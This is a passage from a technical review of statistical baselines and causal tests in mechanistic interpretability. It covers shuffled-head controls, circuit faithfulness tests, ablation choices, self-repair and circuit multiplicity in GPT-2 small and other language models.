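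In Llama-3.2-3B, the fit was excellent ($R^2$ of 0.95), and the erasure had a clear but small effect, 0.28% of the shift from changing the hint itself. Random directions with the same statistical shape as the model's activations had a smaller effect than the fitted direction in all three runs, but directions fitted by the same procedure to shuffled option labels reproduced 61 to 76% of its effect. The shuffled fits still used real differences between prompts with different hints, so they kept much of what made the original direction effective but lost the identity of the option. Eftekharizadeh had decided beforehand that the shuffled-label null must reliably reproduce less than 50% of the effect, so the result failed this test.

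The shuffled comparison is imperfect because scrambling also changed which pairs of options the fit combined. But the edits were about the same size, with a typical ratio of 0.83 to 1.04, so a difference in size can't explain the failure. For heads, the equivalent of random directions is random sets of heads from the same layers as the claimed heads, chosen without the search.

Song and colleagues' induction score measures attention 24 tokens back. An experimenter could build the stricter null for their test by scoring heads at another distance, keeping the top ten, and applying the same screening and swaps. This would show how large a gap the procedure produces between the two kinds of shuffle without induction. Using each distance from 2 to 23 gives 22 runs, so the smallest possible p-value is $1/23$, about 0.04.

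### Tests of six published circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed formal tests for claims about circuits, which are sets of connections between heads and MLPs thought to perform a task. They tested six circuits. Two were synthetic, built by compiling a short program into a transformer's weights, so the correct circuit was known. Researchers had already discovered the other four in trained models. The indirect-object circuit and the greater-than circuit, which completes a range of years with a later year, are both in GPT-2 small. The induction circuit is in a two-layer transformer, and the docstring circuit is in a four-layer one.

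Three tests were strict:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit alone should do better than the full model on about half of the inputs and worse on the other half.
- **Independence:** with the circuit removed, the model's scores should no longer be related to the full model's scores.
- **Minimality:** every connection should matter more than connections from a randomly added path.

Shi and colleagues also compared the damage from removing each discovered circuit with the damage from removing 100 random circuits of the same size.

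| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality | Beats random circuits from the rest of the model | Beats random circuits from the whole model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two synthetic circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass | Not reported | Not reported |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass | Yes | Yes |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail | Yes | Yes |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail | Yes | Yes |
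| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Unclear | Yes | No |

It is unclear whether the docstring circuit passed minimality, because the main results list it as passing but the appendix lists only the induction and synthetic circuits. The four discovered circuits failed equivalence by wide margins, beating their full models on 3% (induction), 24% (indirect object), 7% (greater-than) and 10% (docstring) of inputs.

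Passing the independence test is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test may have missed a relationship, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often it does. They also computed its p-values as $k/B$, and they report 0.000 for the greater-than circuit, a value that Phipson and Smyth warned is impossible. The correct value would still be small, so the conclusion would not change.

The comparison with random circuits uses a different null hypothesis from Huang's. Its null is that the circuit beats at most 90% of random circuits, and rejecting this at the 0.05 level takes at least 96 wins out of 100. A circuit that won all 100 would get a p-value of $0.9^{100}$, about 0.00003, where the Monte Carlo formula gives 0.0099. Both p-values are valid, but they differ because the first tests whether the circuit is in the top tenth and the second tests whether it is a random draw.

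Both GPT-2 small circuits beat the random circuits but failed every strict test, so beating random circuits is a much easier test to pass. Shi and colleagues could remove about half the connections in the greater-than circuit, and about 20% of those in the indirect-object circuit, with little effect on how well either circuit matched the model.

### Looking at the results before the end

The Monte Carlo p-value assumes that the experimenter fixed $B$ in advance. In practice people look at the first results and draw more controls if they aren't significant. Someone who checks after 19 draws and, if the result isn't significant, again after 39 has a 6.2% chance of a false positive at the 5% level, and further checks raise that chance.

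Fischer and Ramdas (2024), in *Sequential Monte-Carlo testing by betting*, developed a test that lets the experimenter check the result after every draw. An imaginary gambler starts with one dollar and, before each draw, bets on whether the next control will beat the claimed set. Under the null hypothesis, if $L$ of the first $t-1$ controls have beaten it, the next one does so with probability $(L+1)/(t+1)$, and the bets pay fair odds for that probability. If the null hypothesis is true, the gambler can't expect to profit and has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 dollars, so the experimenter can stop and reject it once the gambler has 20 dollars.

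The simplest strategy bets everything on the claimed set each time. The first win doubles the dollar, the second multiplies it by $3/2$, and the third by $4/3$. After $T$ straight wins the gambler has $T+1$ dollars, so reaching 20 takes 19 wins, the same number as in the ordinary test. A single loss leaves the gambler with nothing, so Fischer and Ramdas recommend more cautious bets that survive a few losses. In their simulations, these often stopped sooner than an older sequential method without losing power. *Multiple testing with anytime-valid Monte Carlo p-values* (2024) extends the approach to many tests at once, which would suit a scan of all 144 heads.

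The saving in compute hardly matters for GPT-2 small, but it could matter a lot for larger models, where a thousand edited runs take a lot of compute. The protection against looking at the results early is useful for models of any size.

In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) applied similar betting methods to a different source of randomness, the sample of prompts. These methods give a confidence interval for the size of an effect that stays valid however often the experimenter checks it. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, Asiaee restored the normal outputs of a group of heads in runs on altered prompts and measured the fraction of normal behaviour recovered. For a 13-head circuit, 102 samples were enough to establish an average recovery of at least 90%, and 357 were enough for at least 95%. A standard method that does not account for how little the scores vary needed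 1,875 samples for the 90% claim. For three name-mover heads alone, the 90% claim took 110 samples and the 95% claim took 840.

An experimenter who scans many components and reports the best one still has to correct for the search. Asiaee suggests dividing the error rate among the candidates. The intervals also apply only to the chosen score and kind of edit. In a separate experiment on a small image classifier, raising the share of swapped activations from 10% to 50% lowered the best method's estimated fidelity from 0.99 to 0.69.

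## When does a shuffled or random baseline mislead?

An experimenter can misread a result even when a set of heads beats every control. A small p-value shows only that two kinds of edit had different effects. Explaining the difference requires knowing what each edit did inside the model, and swapping weights often doesn't do what the experimenter intended.

### Outside weights may only switch a head off

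"Shuffle outside" is meant to show what happens when an induction head attends to the wrong position. In GPT-2 small, that position is very often the first in the text, which many heads attend to regardless of the token there. This is called an attention sink. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* measured it on 300 texts (film reviews, maths problems and code), each cut to 40 tokens. Tokens in the second half of a text gave 56.3% of their attention to the first position, averaged over all heads in layers 3 to 10.

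The first position's large share of attention comes mostly from the query-bias term in the attention score, $b_QW_K^{\top}x_j^{\top}$. The first layer's MLP turns the first position embedding into a vector with very large values in three of its 768 coordinates. In almost every layer, $b_QW_K^{\top}$ is largest in those coordinates, so the first position gets a high score from every query. Setting the query biases to zero cut its share of attention to 25.1%. Replacing the first position embedding with the second cut it to 1.7%, while blanking out the identity of the first token left it at 56.1%.

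A head that attends only to the first position is nearly switched off. The first token can't attend to later ones, so the residual stream there depends only on that token and its position. The head therefore writes the same vector at every later position, with no information about which token to copy next. If most outside donors behave this way, "shuffle outside" measures what the model loses when its induction heads stop attending to the right token. It doesn't show that the imported QK matrices read from the wrong subspace, which is what the bridge hypothesis is about.

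A shuffled-head baseline also depends on which query bias is used. A donor head copied with its own bias probably keeps its attention sink, while one combined with the recipient's bias may attend almost anywhere. Two replications that differ only in this choice would have different controls.

A third arm can separate the loss of the old pattern from the effects of the new one. It keeps the listed heads' weights but replaces their attention patterns with one that ignores the text. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) does this to groups of heads by making each position attend equally to itself and all earlier positions. On a 25-token block repeated three times, the 60th token would spread its attention over 60 positions. Only two of them hold the token it should copy, so that token gets 3.3% of the attention. For GPT-2 small, a pattern that puts all the attention on the first position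 is also worth trying, since it imitates a pure sink.

If the outside shuffle does about as much damage as the plain pattern ablation, the donors have probably switched the heads off. More damage suggests that the new patterns cause additional harm, for example by making heads copy the wrong tokens. If the outside shuffle does less damage, some donors still direct attention to useful tokens. Recording how much attention each edited head gives to the first token and to the token it should copy would show which donors are responsible.

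### Weights moved between layers meet a different input

Correcting for each layer's gains and offsets makes an imported QK matrix compute the same function of the normalised residual stream as it did in its original layer, but the stream itself still differs between layers.

Each layer adds to the residual stream, which usually makes the vector longer. Layer normalisation then rescales the whole vector to a standard length. The label that head 4.11 writes in layer 4 is therefore a smaller part of what layer 9 reads than of what layer 5 reads.

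As a hypothetical example, suppose the residual stream vector is 20% longer in layer 9 than in layer 5. If a QK matrix moves from layer 5 to layer 9, the label in the key and the current token's identity in the query are both weaker by a factor of 1.2, so the matching score falls by a factor of 1.44. In layer 5, a match that scores 8 points above 59 equally poor competitors gets 98% of the attention. In layer 9, its lead shrinks to 5.56 points and its share to 81%. The right token still gets most of the attention, but with many heads and a harder text, such losses could add up to a visible drop that is unrelated to whether the heads share a role.

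Both arms of the experiment move matrices between layers, but the outside arm moves them further. Shuffling the ten induction heads that Song and colleagues list for GPT-2 small, so that every head changes place, moves a QK matrix 1.6 layers on average. Drawing a donor at random from the other 134 heads moves it 3.3 layers on average. This difference in distance may explain some of the gap between the arms. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their interpretation relies on a simplified form of attention, and their formula leaves out layer normalisation.

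Their list of ten induction heads allows a simple test for layer mismatch, because four of the heads are in layer 5 and three are in layer 7. There are nine ways to permute the four so that every head moves, and two ways to permute the three, so 18 shuffles move seven of the ten QK matrices within their own layers. The experimenter can compare these with shuffles of the same seven heads that move matrices between layers 5 and 7. If the shuffles across layers do clearly more damage, the mismatch is the likely cause. For the outside arm, the experimenter can test for the same effect by plotting damage against the number of layers moved, or avoid it by using donors from the same layer.

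### Other heads can make up for the loss

Heads can have a role even when editing them changes almost nothing. The best-known example is the name movers in GPT-2 small. When all three are removed, backup heads take over, and performance drops so little that a comparison with random sets of three heads could easily miss the effect.

Wang and colleagues found that four of the eight backup heads behave much like name movers even when the name movers are intact. The other four copy both names equally or favour the repeated one. They guessed that the backup heads arose from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages redundancy.

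Some of the recovery doesn't depend on backup components. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studies head 10.7, one of the negative name movers. When earlier layers already predict a token that has appeared in the text, this head attends to the token and lowers its logit, which usually helps by keeping the model from repeating words too readily. Once the name movers are removed, the head has much less to suppress, so it stops lowering the correct answer's logit. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 together accounted for 39% of the recovery. The paper also reports evidence of copy suppression in models trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the full explanation.

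This kind of compensation, called self-repair, also happens on ordinary text. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) studied several models, including GPT-2 small, and replaced one head's output at a time with its output on unrelated text. They compared the head's direct effect, the amount its output adds to the correct token's logit, with the fall in that logit after the replacement. If a head's direct effect is 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3.

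Part of the repair is a side effect of arithmetic. Before the unembedding, layer normalisation divides the stream by a factor $S$ proportional to its length. Removing a head tends to shorten the stream, so the new factor $S'$ is smaller and everything left in the stream counts for more. If nothing else in the model responds, the change in the correct logit is

$$\Delta\text{logit}=\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE},$$

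where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Take a logit of 15, a head whose direct effect falls by 0.5, and a ratio $S/S'$ of 1.02. The logit changes by $0.30-0.51=-0.21$, so a 2% change in the length of the stream hides more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat the figure as a rough guide. Repair varied so much from token to token that the model sometimes did better without the head, so no fixed correction factor will undo it.

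Rushing and Nanda add, from informal observation, that previous-token and induction heads don't seem to be repaired. That is mildly reassuring for experiments on induction, but there are also many induction heads, and they can cover for one another without any repair. Song and colleagues removed up to 250 of the 5,120 heads in Llama-3-70B and tested the model on grade-school maths problems:

| Heads removed | 0 | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 250 |
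|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | 89% | 88% | 92% | 86% | 60% | 51% |
| Random heads | 89% | 90% | 90% | 89% | 88% | 87% |

An experimenter who stopped at 150 heads would have found almost nothing. The result also depends on the prompts. Song and colleagues found that removing 50 induction heads barely reduced their models' accuracy on ordinary versions of the indirect-object task and of a task that sorts objects into categories. When arbitrary symbols replaced the names or category labels, removing the heads reduced accuracy a lot. They suggest that the models rely on memorised facts in the ordinary versions.

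If two groups of heads can each do a job alone, removing either group does nothing and removing both destroys the behaviour, so a test that removes one group at a time misses both. Wang and colleagues looked for this problem by removing the same heads from their 26-head circuit and from the full model. If the circuit is complete, the removal should hurt both equally. It did when they removed a random set or a whole class of heads, but a search for the worst case found sets that left the two logit differences as much as 3.09 apart, which is 87% of the full model's original logit difference.

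An edit that does no damage is weak evidence that the edited heads have no role until the experimenter has checked whether other components compensate for them. One check is to measure each head's direct effect as well as the total damage. A large direct effect with little total damage suggests compensation. Another check is to remove the components suspected of compensating, then repeat the edit.

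Freezing later components at their normal values also stops them from responding to the shuffle. When shuffling OV circuits, it is safer to freeze only the normalisation factors, because freezing attention patterns hides what previous-token heads contribute to induction.

### The replacement changes the verdict

Every edit puts something in the place of a head's normal output, and the choice can decide the result. Wang and colleagues' figure of 87% for the indirect-object circuit rests on mean ablation that spared only the token positions named in the circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the same circuit with other reasonable choices:

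- Cutting individual connections outside the circuit, instead of replacing whole heads, gave a median score well above 100%. The circuit alone then favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did.
- Using activations from a single other prompt instead of averages lowered the scores, although for cut connections the difference was not statistically significant.
- Sparing the circuit's heads at every token position, or at the named positions only, changed the scores as well, with lower scores when the test ignored positions.

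Cutting connections is arguably the fairest test, because Wang and colleagues describe their circuit as a set of connections.

The percentage of the full model's logit difference that a circuit recovers also depends on whether you average before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 0.3. Averaging the logit differences first gives 1.65/2.05, or 80%. Dividing first gives 75% and 300%, which average to 188%. Miller and colleagues found the same pattern in real data, where some prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent.

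Replacement activations can add information of their own. In one test, Pythia-2.8B has to name which of three sports a famous player plays. When Miller and colleagues replaced the relevant activations throughout the model with averages, accuracy was about a third, the same as guessing. When they used activations from a prompt about a player of a different sport, accuracy was 0%. It was lower because those activations carried evidence for a wrong answer, not because the model was more disabled.

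Miller and colleagues conclude that the value used to replace a connection's output is part of the definition of the task. In a tiny transformer built to count letters, one connection carries only the positions of the tokens. Zeroing it breaks the model, which suggests it belongs in the circuit, but swapping in its value from another prompt changes nothing because the positions are the same in every prompt. By that second test, the connection doesn't belong.

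Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, propose a way to reduce the side effects. They distinguish deletion, the loss of the information a component carried, from spoofing, the harm done by whatever takes its place. Their method replaces the component's output with the constant $a^*$ that hurts the model least:

$$a^{*}=\arg\min_{a}\;\mathbb{E}_{X}\,L\bigl(M_A(X,a),\,M(X)\bigr),$$

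where $M(X)$ is the normal output on prompt $X$, $M_A(X,a)$ is the output with component $A$ fixed at $a$, and $L$ measures how far apart they are. Gradient descent finds the constant, starting from the component's average. The damage can't exceed that of zero, mean or resample ablation. Zero and the mean are themselves constants, and resampling draws a replacement at random without regard to the prompt, so on average it can't beat the best one.

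For the median head or MLP on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, optimal ablation did 33.0% as much damage as mean ablation, 17.7% as much as resample ablation and 11.1% as much as zero ablation. On this account, about two-thirds of the damage from mean ablation typically comes from spoofing.

The choice of ablation method also affects how circuits found by hand compare with those found by automated search. When Li and Janson used methods other than optimal ablation, their searches found circuits with fewer connections than the hand-found indirect-object circuit and 84–85% less loss. With optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less loss, so the hand-found circuit looks close to the best available.

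Optimal ablation fits its constant to the task, so the constant can supply anything that is true of every prompt, such as the fact that the next word is a name. If the head's job was to provide that fact, the head will look unimportant. The method is therefore better for studying what a head does with a particular prompt than how the model recognises the task.

Swapping a head's weights is also a kind of replacement, and QK matrices from outside the ten listed heads seem likely to make a head send misleading information to later layers. An induction head with an outside QK matrix still copies tokens, but from the wrong positions. The experimenter can replace the ten heads' outputs with constants, fitted together to minimize the damage, and compare the remaining damage with that of the outside shuffle. If the shuffle does several times as much damage, much of its effect is interference, and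 the gap between "shuffle within" and "shuffle outside" overstates how much the original matrices contribute. For claims that rest on ablation, the simplest check is to repeat the whole comparison, including the controls, with two or three kinds of replacement and see whether the claimed heads still have larger effects than the controls.

### A mild loss from shuffling within the list

Three explanations fit the mild effect of "shuffle within", including the one Song and colleagues favour, that the QK matrices are interchangeable.

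The model may already give the correct token a probability close to 1, because the test scores only the third copy of a block and the pattern has appeared twice by then. Suppose the log-odds of the correct token are 8, which is a probability of 0.9997. Halving them to 4 still leaves a probability of 0.982, so a shuffle could destroy half of the evidence for that token and lower its average probability by less than two percentage points. If the log-odds started at 2, halving them would lower the probability from 0.88 to 0.73.

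Alternatively, a few heads may be enough for the copying. The heavy damage from outside weights shows that the model needs some of the ten listed heads, but not how many. If any three of them can do it, a permutation can break the other seven and still look harmless.

In their other intervention, Song and colleagues estimated a 50-dimensional subspace from the induction heads' QK matrices, then edited the 36 heads with the highest induction scores. Removing the subspace from those heads' QK matrices sharply reduced copying accuracy, while keeping just the subspace reduced it only slightly. This makes it a little more likely that the heads read from shared directions, and editing 36 heads makes it harder for other heads to compensate. But heads can share a subspace and still use it differently, so one head's matrix may fail when it replaces another's. Song and colleagues also don't describe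 a control that removes a random 50-dimensional subspace from the same heads.

Three further tests would distinguish between the explanations. The most direct one measures attention rather than the model's output. For each of the 90 ordered pairs of listed heads, the experimenter replaces the second head's QK matrix with the first's, leaves the other nine listed heads unchanged, and records how much attention the edited head gives to the token it should copy.

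| Test | If the matrices are interchangeable | If a few heads are enough | If the model is near its ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try each QK matrix in each other slot and record its attention | Nearly all 90 combinations find the right token | Only some do | Could go either way |
| Repeat the shuffle with only three listed heads working | Still little damage | Much more damage | More damage, because the spare margin is gone |
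| Score the second copy of the block, in log-odds | Small loss | Small loss | A large loss appears |

The explanations are compatible, so the experimenter should run all three tests. If most of the 90 combinations work but the loss in log-odds is large, the matrices are roughly interchangeable and the published test was too easy to reveal the harm from swapping them. If only a third of the combinations work, "shuffle within" was mild because the model could do without the rest.

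The same grid works for the OV matrices of the previous-token heads, with a different measurement. The experimenter puts one head's OV matrix in another head's slot and measures how well the induction heads in later layers still find their tokens. The experimenter should start with head 4.11 and leave out the slot of head 9.3. Head 9.3 feeds none of the listed induction heads, so any matrix would seem to work there.

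## Does beating the baseline show a causal role?

Beating the controls supports some claims about a set of heads much better than others, even in an experiment with none of the faults above. Huang ranks such claims by strength, from a mere correlation with the behaviour, through information that a simple classifier can read from the activations, to an effect of an intervention, a contribution specific to the task and finally a role in a mechanism. Huang claims only an intervention effect for the five GPT-2 small heads from the copying task. Adding the comparison with control heads to the stronger part of this ranking gives four claims:

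| Claim about a set of heads | Evidence it needs | Does a shuffled-head experiment supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| They have an effect | Editing them changes the behaviour on held-out data | Yes, "shuffle outside" is enough |
| They have a larger effect than control heads | The same edit to other heads does less damage | Only with an extra arm that edits heads not on the list |
| Their effect is specific to the task | The edit harms this task more than others, and heads chosen for other tasks matter less here | Only if the experimenter repeats the swaps on other tasks |
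| They have a named role in a mechanism | Measurements of what they read and write, and correct predictions about new prompts | In part, because a harmless "shuffle within" suggests a shared job without showing what it is |

Song and colleagues edited the same ten listed heads in both arms and changed only where the new matrices came from, so their comparison shows which matrices work in those heads. It doesn't show that GPT-2 small depends more on those heads than on any other ten. To test that, an experimenter would add an arm that gives outside QK matrices to ten unlisted heads from the same layers, then compare the damage.

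### Two sets of five heads in GPT-2 small

Huang's five heads, which beat both random and layer-matched controls, are 0.0, 0.7, 0.10, 1.3 and 11.0. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* lists 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.2 and 7.10 as the five strongest induction heads, and all of these are also on Song and colleagues' list. The two sets have no head in common, although both studies measured copying from earlier in the prompt, so having the largest effect on a copying task does not identify a head as an induction head.

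One likely reason is that Huang ranked heads by removing them one at a time. Induction heads can compensate for one another, so each may look unimportant alone even though removing all five eliminates most of the copying of random blocks. A head in layer 0 may have no substitute if every later layer reads its output, and a single-head ranking would then tend to place it above heads that can replace one another.

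The choice of edit may also affect the result. Huang set the heads' outputs to zero, which later layers never received in training, and notes that replacing them with averages would have been a natural check.

Huang's prompts may not require induction. They list four words and then repeat the first three, so the answer is always four tokens back and is the only word that appears once. GPT-2 small could therefore find it by position, or by ruling out the repeated words, much as it rules out the repeated name in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Wang and colleagues class head 0.10 as a duplicate-token head in that task, which fits the second possibility. Nobody has tested whether the model solves Huang's prompts in either of these ways. Varying the number of words between the two copies would remove the positional shortcut, and repeating all four words before the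 final three would remove the other, because the answer would then be a repeated word too.

The induction heads' attention patterns would help decide between these explanations. If removing Huang's four early heads makes 5.5 and 6.9 stop attending to the right word, the early heads probably supply information that induction needs. If 5.5 and 6.9 still attend to it, the damage happens elsewhere. Head 11.0 is in the last layer, so it can't affect the induction heads and must act on what they have written or on something unrelated.

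Finding a group that contains the induction heads doesn't show what each member does either. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* sorted heads into communities by how strongly their weights connect. One community contains all five induction heads and two of the three name movers from the indirect-object circuit. Removing this community destroys 94.7% of the copying gain, but that doesn't show that the name movers are induction heads.

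### Specific to the task, or important for everything?

Huang tested specificity by keeping the heads fixed and changing the task from copying to addition, and found no robust difference from random heads. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, kept the task fixed and changed which components they removed. They studied five language models on six tasks, including addition, indirect object identification and multiple-choice science questions. They used two automated methods to score every head and MLP on 1,000 prompts per task. A task's circuit consisted of the components that ranked in the top 10% for at least half of its prompts.

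Let $\Delta_A^B$ be the fall in accuracy on task $A$ after removing the circuit for task $B$. The specificity gap for task $A$ is

$$G_A=\Delta_A^A-\frac{1}{5}\sum_{B\neq A}\Delta_A^B,$$

the damage from removing the task's own circuit minus the average damage from removing the other five.

The circuits were consistent across prompts. For the typical model and task, 88.6% of the components found on a single prompt belonged to the task's circuit under one scoring method and 78.4% under the other. On most tasks, removing the circuit also did more damage than removing a random set with the same number of heads and MLPs. But the average specificity gap was only 0.7 percentage points under one method and 5.4 under the other, so removing another task's circuit usually did about as much damage. The circuits therefore tell us little about any particular task, even though most of them beat the random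 baseline.

Circuits made of individual MLP neurons had the opposite problem. Their specificity gaps were 29.4 and 26.8 points, but only about 4% of the neurons found on a typical prompt belonged to the task's circuit.

Much of the overlap between tasks comes from MLPs, so the result applies less directly to lists of heads. In one model, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 MLPs and three heads. One of those heads mainly attended to the first token, like the attention sinks in GPT-2. The accuracy measure may also miss some specificity, because two circuits look equally important if ablating either one reduces accuracy to chance.

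Circuits also depended heavily on the scoring method. The two methods' circuits for the same task shared an average of only 23% of their combined components, whereas one method's circuits for two different tasks shared 56%. A circuit's membership may therefore depend more on the scoring method than on the task.

The same design would suit GPT-2 small better than Huang's comparison with addition, because the model can't do addition. An experimenter could use the same method to choose five heads for copying, five for indirect object identification and five for the greater-than task, then remove each set while measuring only copying. Every score would then be a log-probability on prompts the model handles well.

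### Evidence for a named role

Researchers often support a claim about what a head does with two further tests. They check whether a classifier can read task information from the head's activations, and whether restoring the head's normal activation after an ablation also restores the model's performance. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, added a harder test of whether a head's activation from one prompt can carry a computation into another. If a head encodes "add these times", inserting its activation into a subtraction prompt should move the model's answer towards the sum.

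Quirke ran the test on three chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. When a Qwen model answered questions about clock times, removing five selected heads reduced the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 nats, against at most 0.486 on other kinds of question. Restoring the normal activation of the most important head, 0.0, on the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. However, this head was evidently moving general information about the prompt. Copying its activation from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209 nats, but a control activation from a prompt that required the same computation as the target raised it by 1.338. Without the control, the first increase would have looked like a successful transfer of the operation.

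Across the three models, Quirke lists eight heads or groups of heads that affected the task selectively, held readable task information and passed the repair test on the prompt, but all eight failed the transfer test. The transferred activation did almost nothing in some cases and moved the answer the wrong way in others. In the rest, the controls had a similar effect.

Some of these failures may be due to the method. When Quirke used the same kind of intervention to insert a known function vector for a task into a prompt that didn't specify one, the success rate rose from 0.267 to 0.800. The same vector never succeeded when the prompt specified a different task. The failures with heads also came from prompts with competing instructions, so the heads may carry an operation that this method can't make the model perform on such prompts. The full test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations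 of model and question type.

Transferring activations can work in GPT-2 small. When Wang and colleagues patched the S-inhibition heads, the model preferred the wrong name. The patch carried over which name to avoid, but the task stayed the same. Quirke's test was more demanding because the activation had to change the operation itself.

A shuffled-head experiment moves weights between heads while every head still runs on the real prompt, so it doesn't transfer a head's output from one prompt to another. A transfer test for induction heads could take their outputs at the end of "A B ... A" and insert them at the end of "A C ... A". If the outputs encode that B comes next, B should become more likely and C less likely. The experimenter should also try donor prompts that contain B but no repeated token. If the heads work by induction, their outputs from those prompts should not favour B.

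A causal role should also predict behaviour on unfamiliar prompts. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested the indirect-object circuit this way in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*. The usual description is that GPT-2 small finds the names, discards the repeated one and outputs the other. If the prompt also says that Mary was happy, before the part where John gives the drink, both names occur twice and this procedure gives no answer. The model still preferred "Mary" about 89% of the time.

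| Prompt | Full model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" once, "John" twice | 3.48 | 3.12 |
| Both names twice | 2.12 | 2.72 |
| "Mary" three times, "John" twice | 1.23 | 3.17 |

The isolated circuit did better than the full model on both kinds of unusual prompt. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the isolation procedure, which replaces every connection outside the circuit with an average. The only intact route into the circuit's duplicate-token and induction heads then starts at the second "John", so the procedure itself helps the circuit suppress the right name. In the full model, S-inhibition head 8.6 splits its attention between the second "John" and the second "Mary", but in the isolated circuit it attends mainly to "John".

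The simple description of how the heads work together is incomplete, and the circuit's high score on ordinary prompts did not reveal this. The heads' labels could still be right. Most heads in the circuit kept their usual attention patterns, and the circuits that Nainani and colleagues found for the new prompts reused all of the original heads.

### Different circuits for the same behaviour

A circuit that beats random ones may still be one of many that researchers could have found. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) searched for the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small under 15,840 combinations of reasonable settings, such as the kind of ablation and the measure of performance. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit, and the median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections.

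Mahale then used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a short description of its size and whether it was mainly in the early, middle or late layers. Instability is the probability that two circuits get different descriptions. With circuit size held fixed, it was 0.27 for the discovered circuits and 0.42 for random ones, so the searches found something real. But the most common description placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the next most common in the late layers.

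The comparison had to match circuits by size. When Mahale pooled all sizes, the random circuits looked more stable, at 0.68 against 0.73. Random circuits with 1,000 or more connections touch all 156 heads and MLPs, so they all get the same description.

The discovered circuits also didn't succeed on the same prompts. Two circuits agreed about 60% of the time on whether a prompt's answer was right, but circuits with their success rates would agree almost as often by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

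$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Mahale's value was 0.015, so one circuit's success on a prompt gave almost no information about another's.

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, argue that different circuits can reflect the same computation. They studied copying in five Pythia models, using prompts that contained a five-token sequence, a target token, ten unrelated tokens and the sequence again. The words in the prompts ranged from rare to common. They used an automated search to find 75 circuits, each of which beat all 100 random circuits with the same number of connections.

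The circuits for rare and common words differed, but the differences had little to do with word frequency. In the largest model, Bayat Makou and colleagues took the connections shared by all conditions and added those unique to one frequency group. Accuracy rose by 0.756 on that group and by 0.733 on the others. Adding the same number of random connections raised accuracy by only 0.010. The added connections therefore did far better than random ones, but calling them "rare-word" or "common-word" connections would be a mistake.

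Repeated searches on the same frequency group also gave different circuits, and these worked equally well on one another's test prompts. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that a search picks one of many interchangeable sets of connections. To check that their method could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow two rules that used different components, and the method detected the difference.

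Mahale answers this argument with the kappa result, because interchangeable circuits should succeed and fail on the same prompts. But about a third of Mahale's circuits have only ten connections, and the lowest accuracy across sizes is 51%, about the same as guessing between two names. Results from circuits that can't do the task don't show whether successful ones are interchangeable.

Correcting for chance agreement with kappa also weakens one piece of evidence on the other side. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that pairs of circuits agree on 78–93% of examples in all but the smallest model. Their circuits are right roughly 88–96% of the time, so two circuits with unrelated errors would agree on about 79–92%. The tests that move connections between frequency groups are much better evidence. The two studies used different models, tasks and kinds of variation, so both may be right. Running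 the transfer tests on Mahale's most accurate circuits would show whether the indirect-object circuits are also interchangeable.

A random baseline evaluates the set of heads as a whole. If ten induction heads beat random heads, some of the ten may contribute nothing, and another set might do just as well.

### What a finite experiment can certify

Running more trials can't always settle a claim about how a network works. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, worked out when a finite number of interventions can. Take the mechanism that the network really has, and find the most similar one, as judged by the available experiments, for which the claim would be false. The information distance $D^*$ measures how much evidence the best mix of experiments gives per trial for telling the two apart. If it is zero, no amount of data can certify the claim. If it is positive,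 a procedure that is sure to certify a true claim, and has at most a probability $\alpha$ of certifying a false one, needs on average at least

$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

trials.

In one example, two tiny networks have zero distance between them, although one has feedback connections and the other is a simple chain. Their outputs have the same probabilities for every input after a certain delay, so no number of input–output trials at that delay can distinguish them. Recording one internal unit as well distinguishes them at odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

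He and colleagues then asked how few heads can carry the answer to an indirect-object prompt in GPT-2 small. They used pairs of prompts that differed only in the repeated name, so the right answers also differed. They replaced some heads' outputs at the last token with those from the other prompt, and counted a success if the model switched to the other prompt's answer. They repeated this for five models with the same architecture, which another group had trained from different random seeds.

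| Model | Best single head | Best pair | Best three heads | Heads needed for over 90% | Interventions to certify that number is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 7.2% | 46.6% | 90.5% | 3 | 93,916 |
| Seed 21 | 42.3% | 96.3% | 99.7% | 2 | 528 |
| Seed 49 | 37.5% | 90.7% | 99.2% | 2 | 43,756 |
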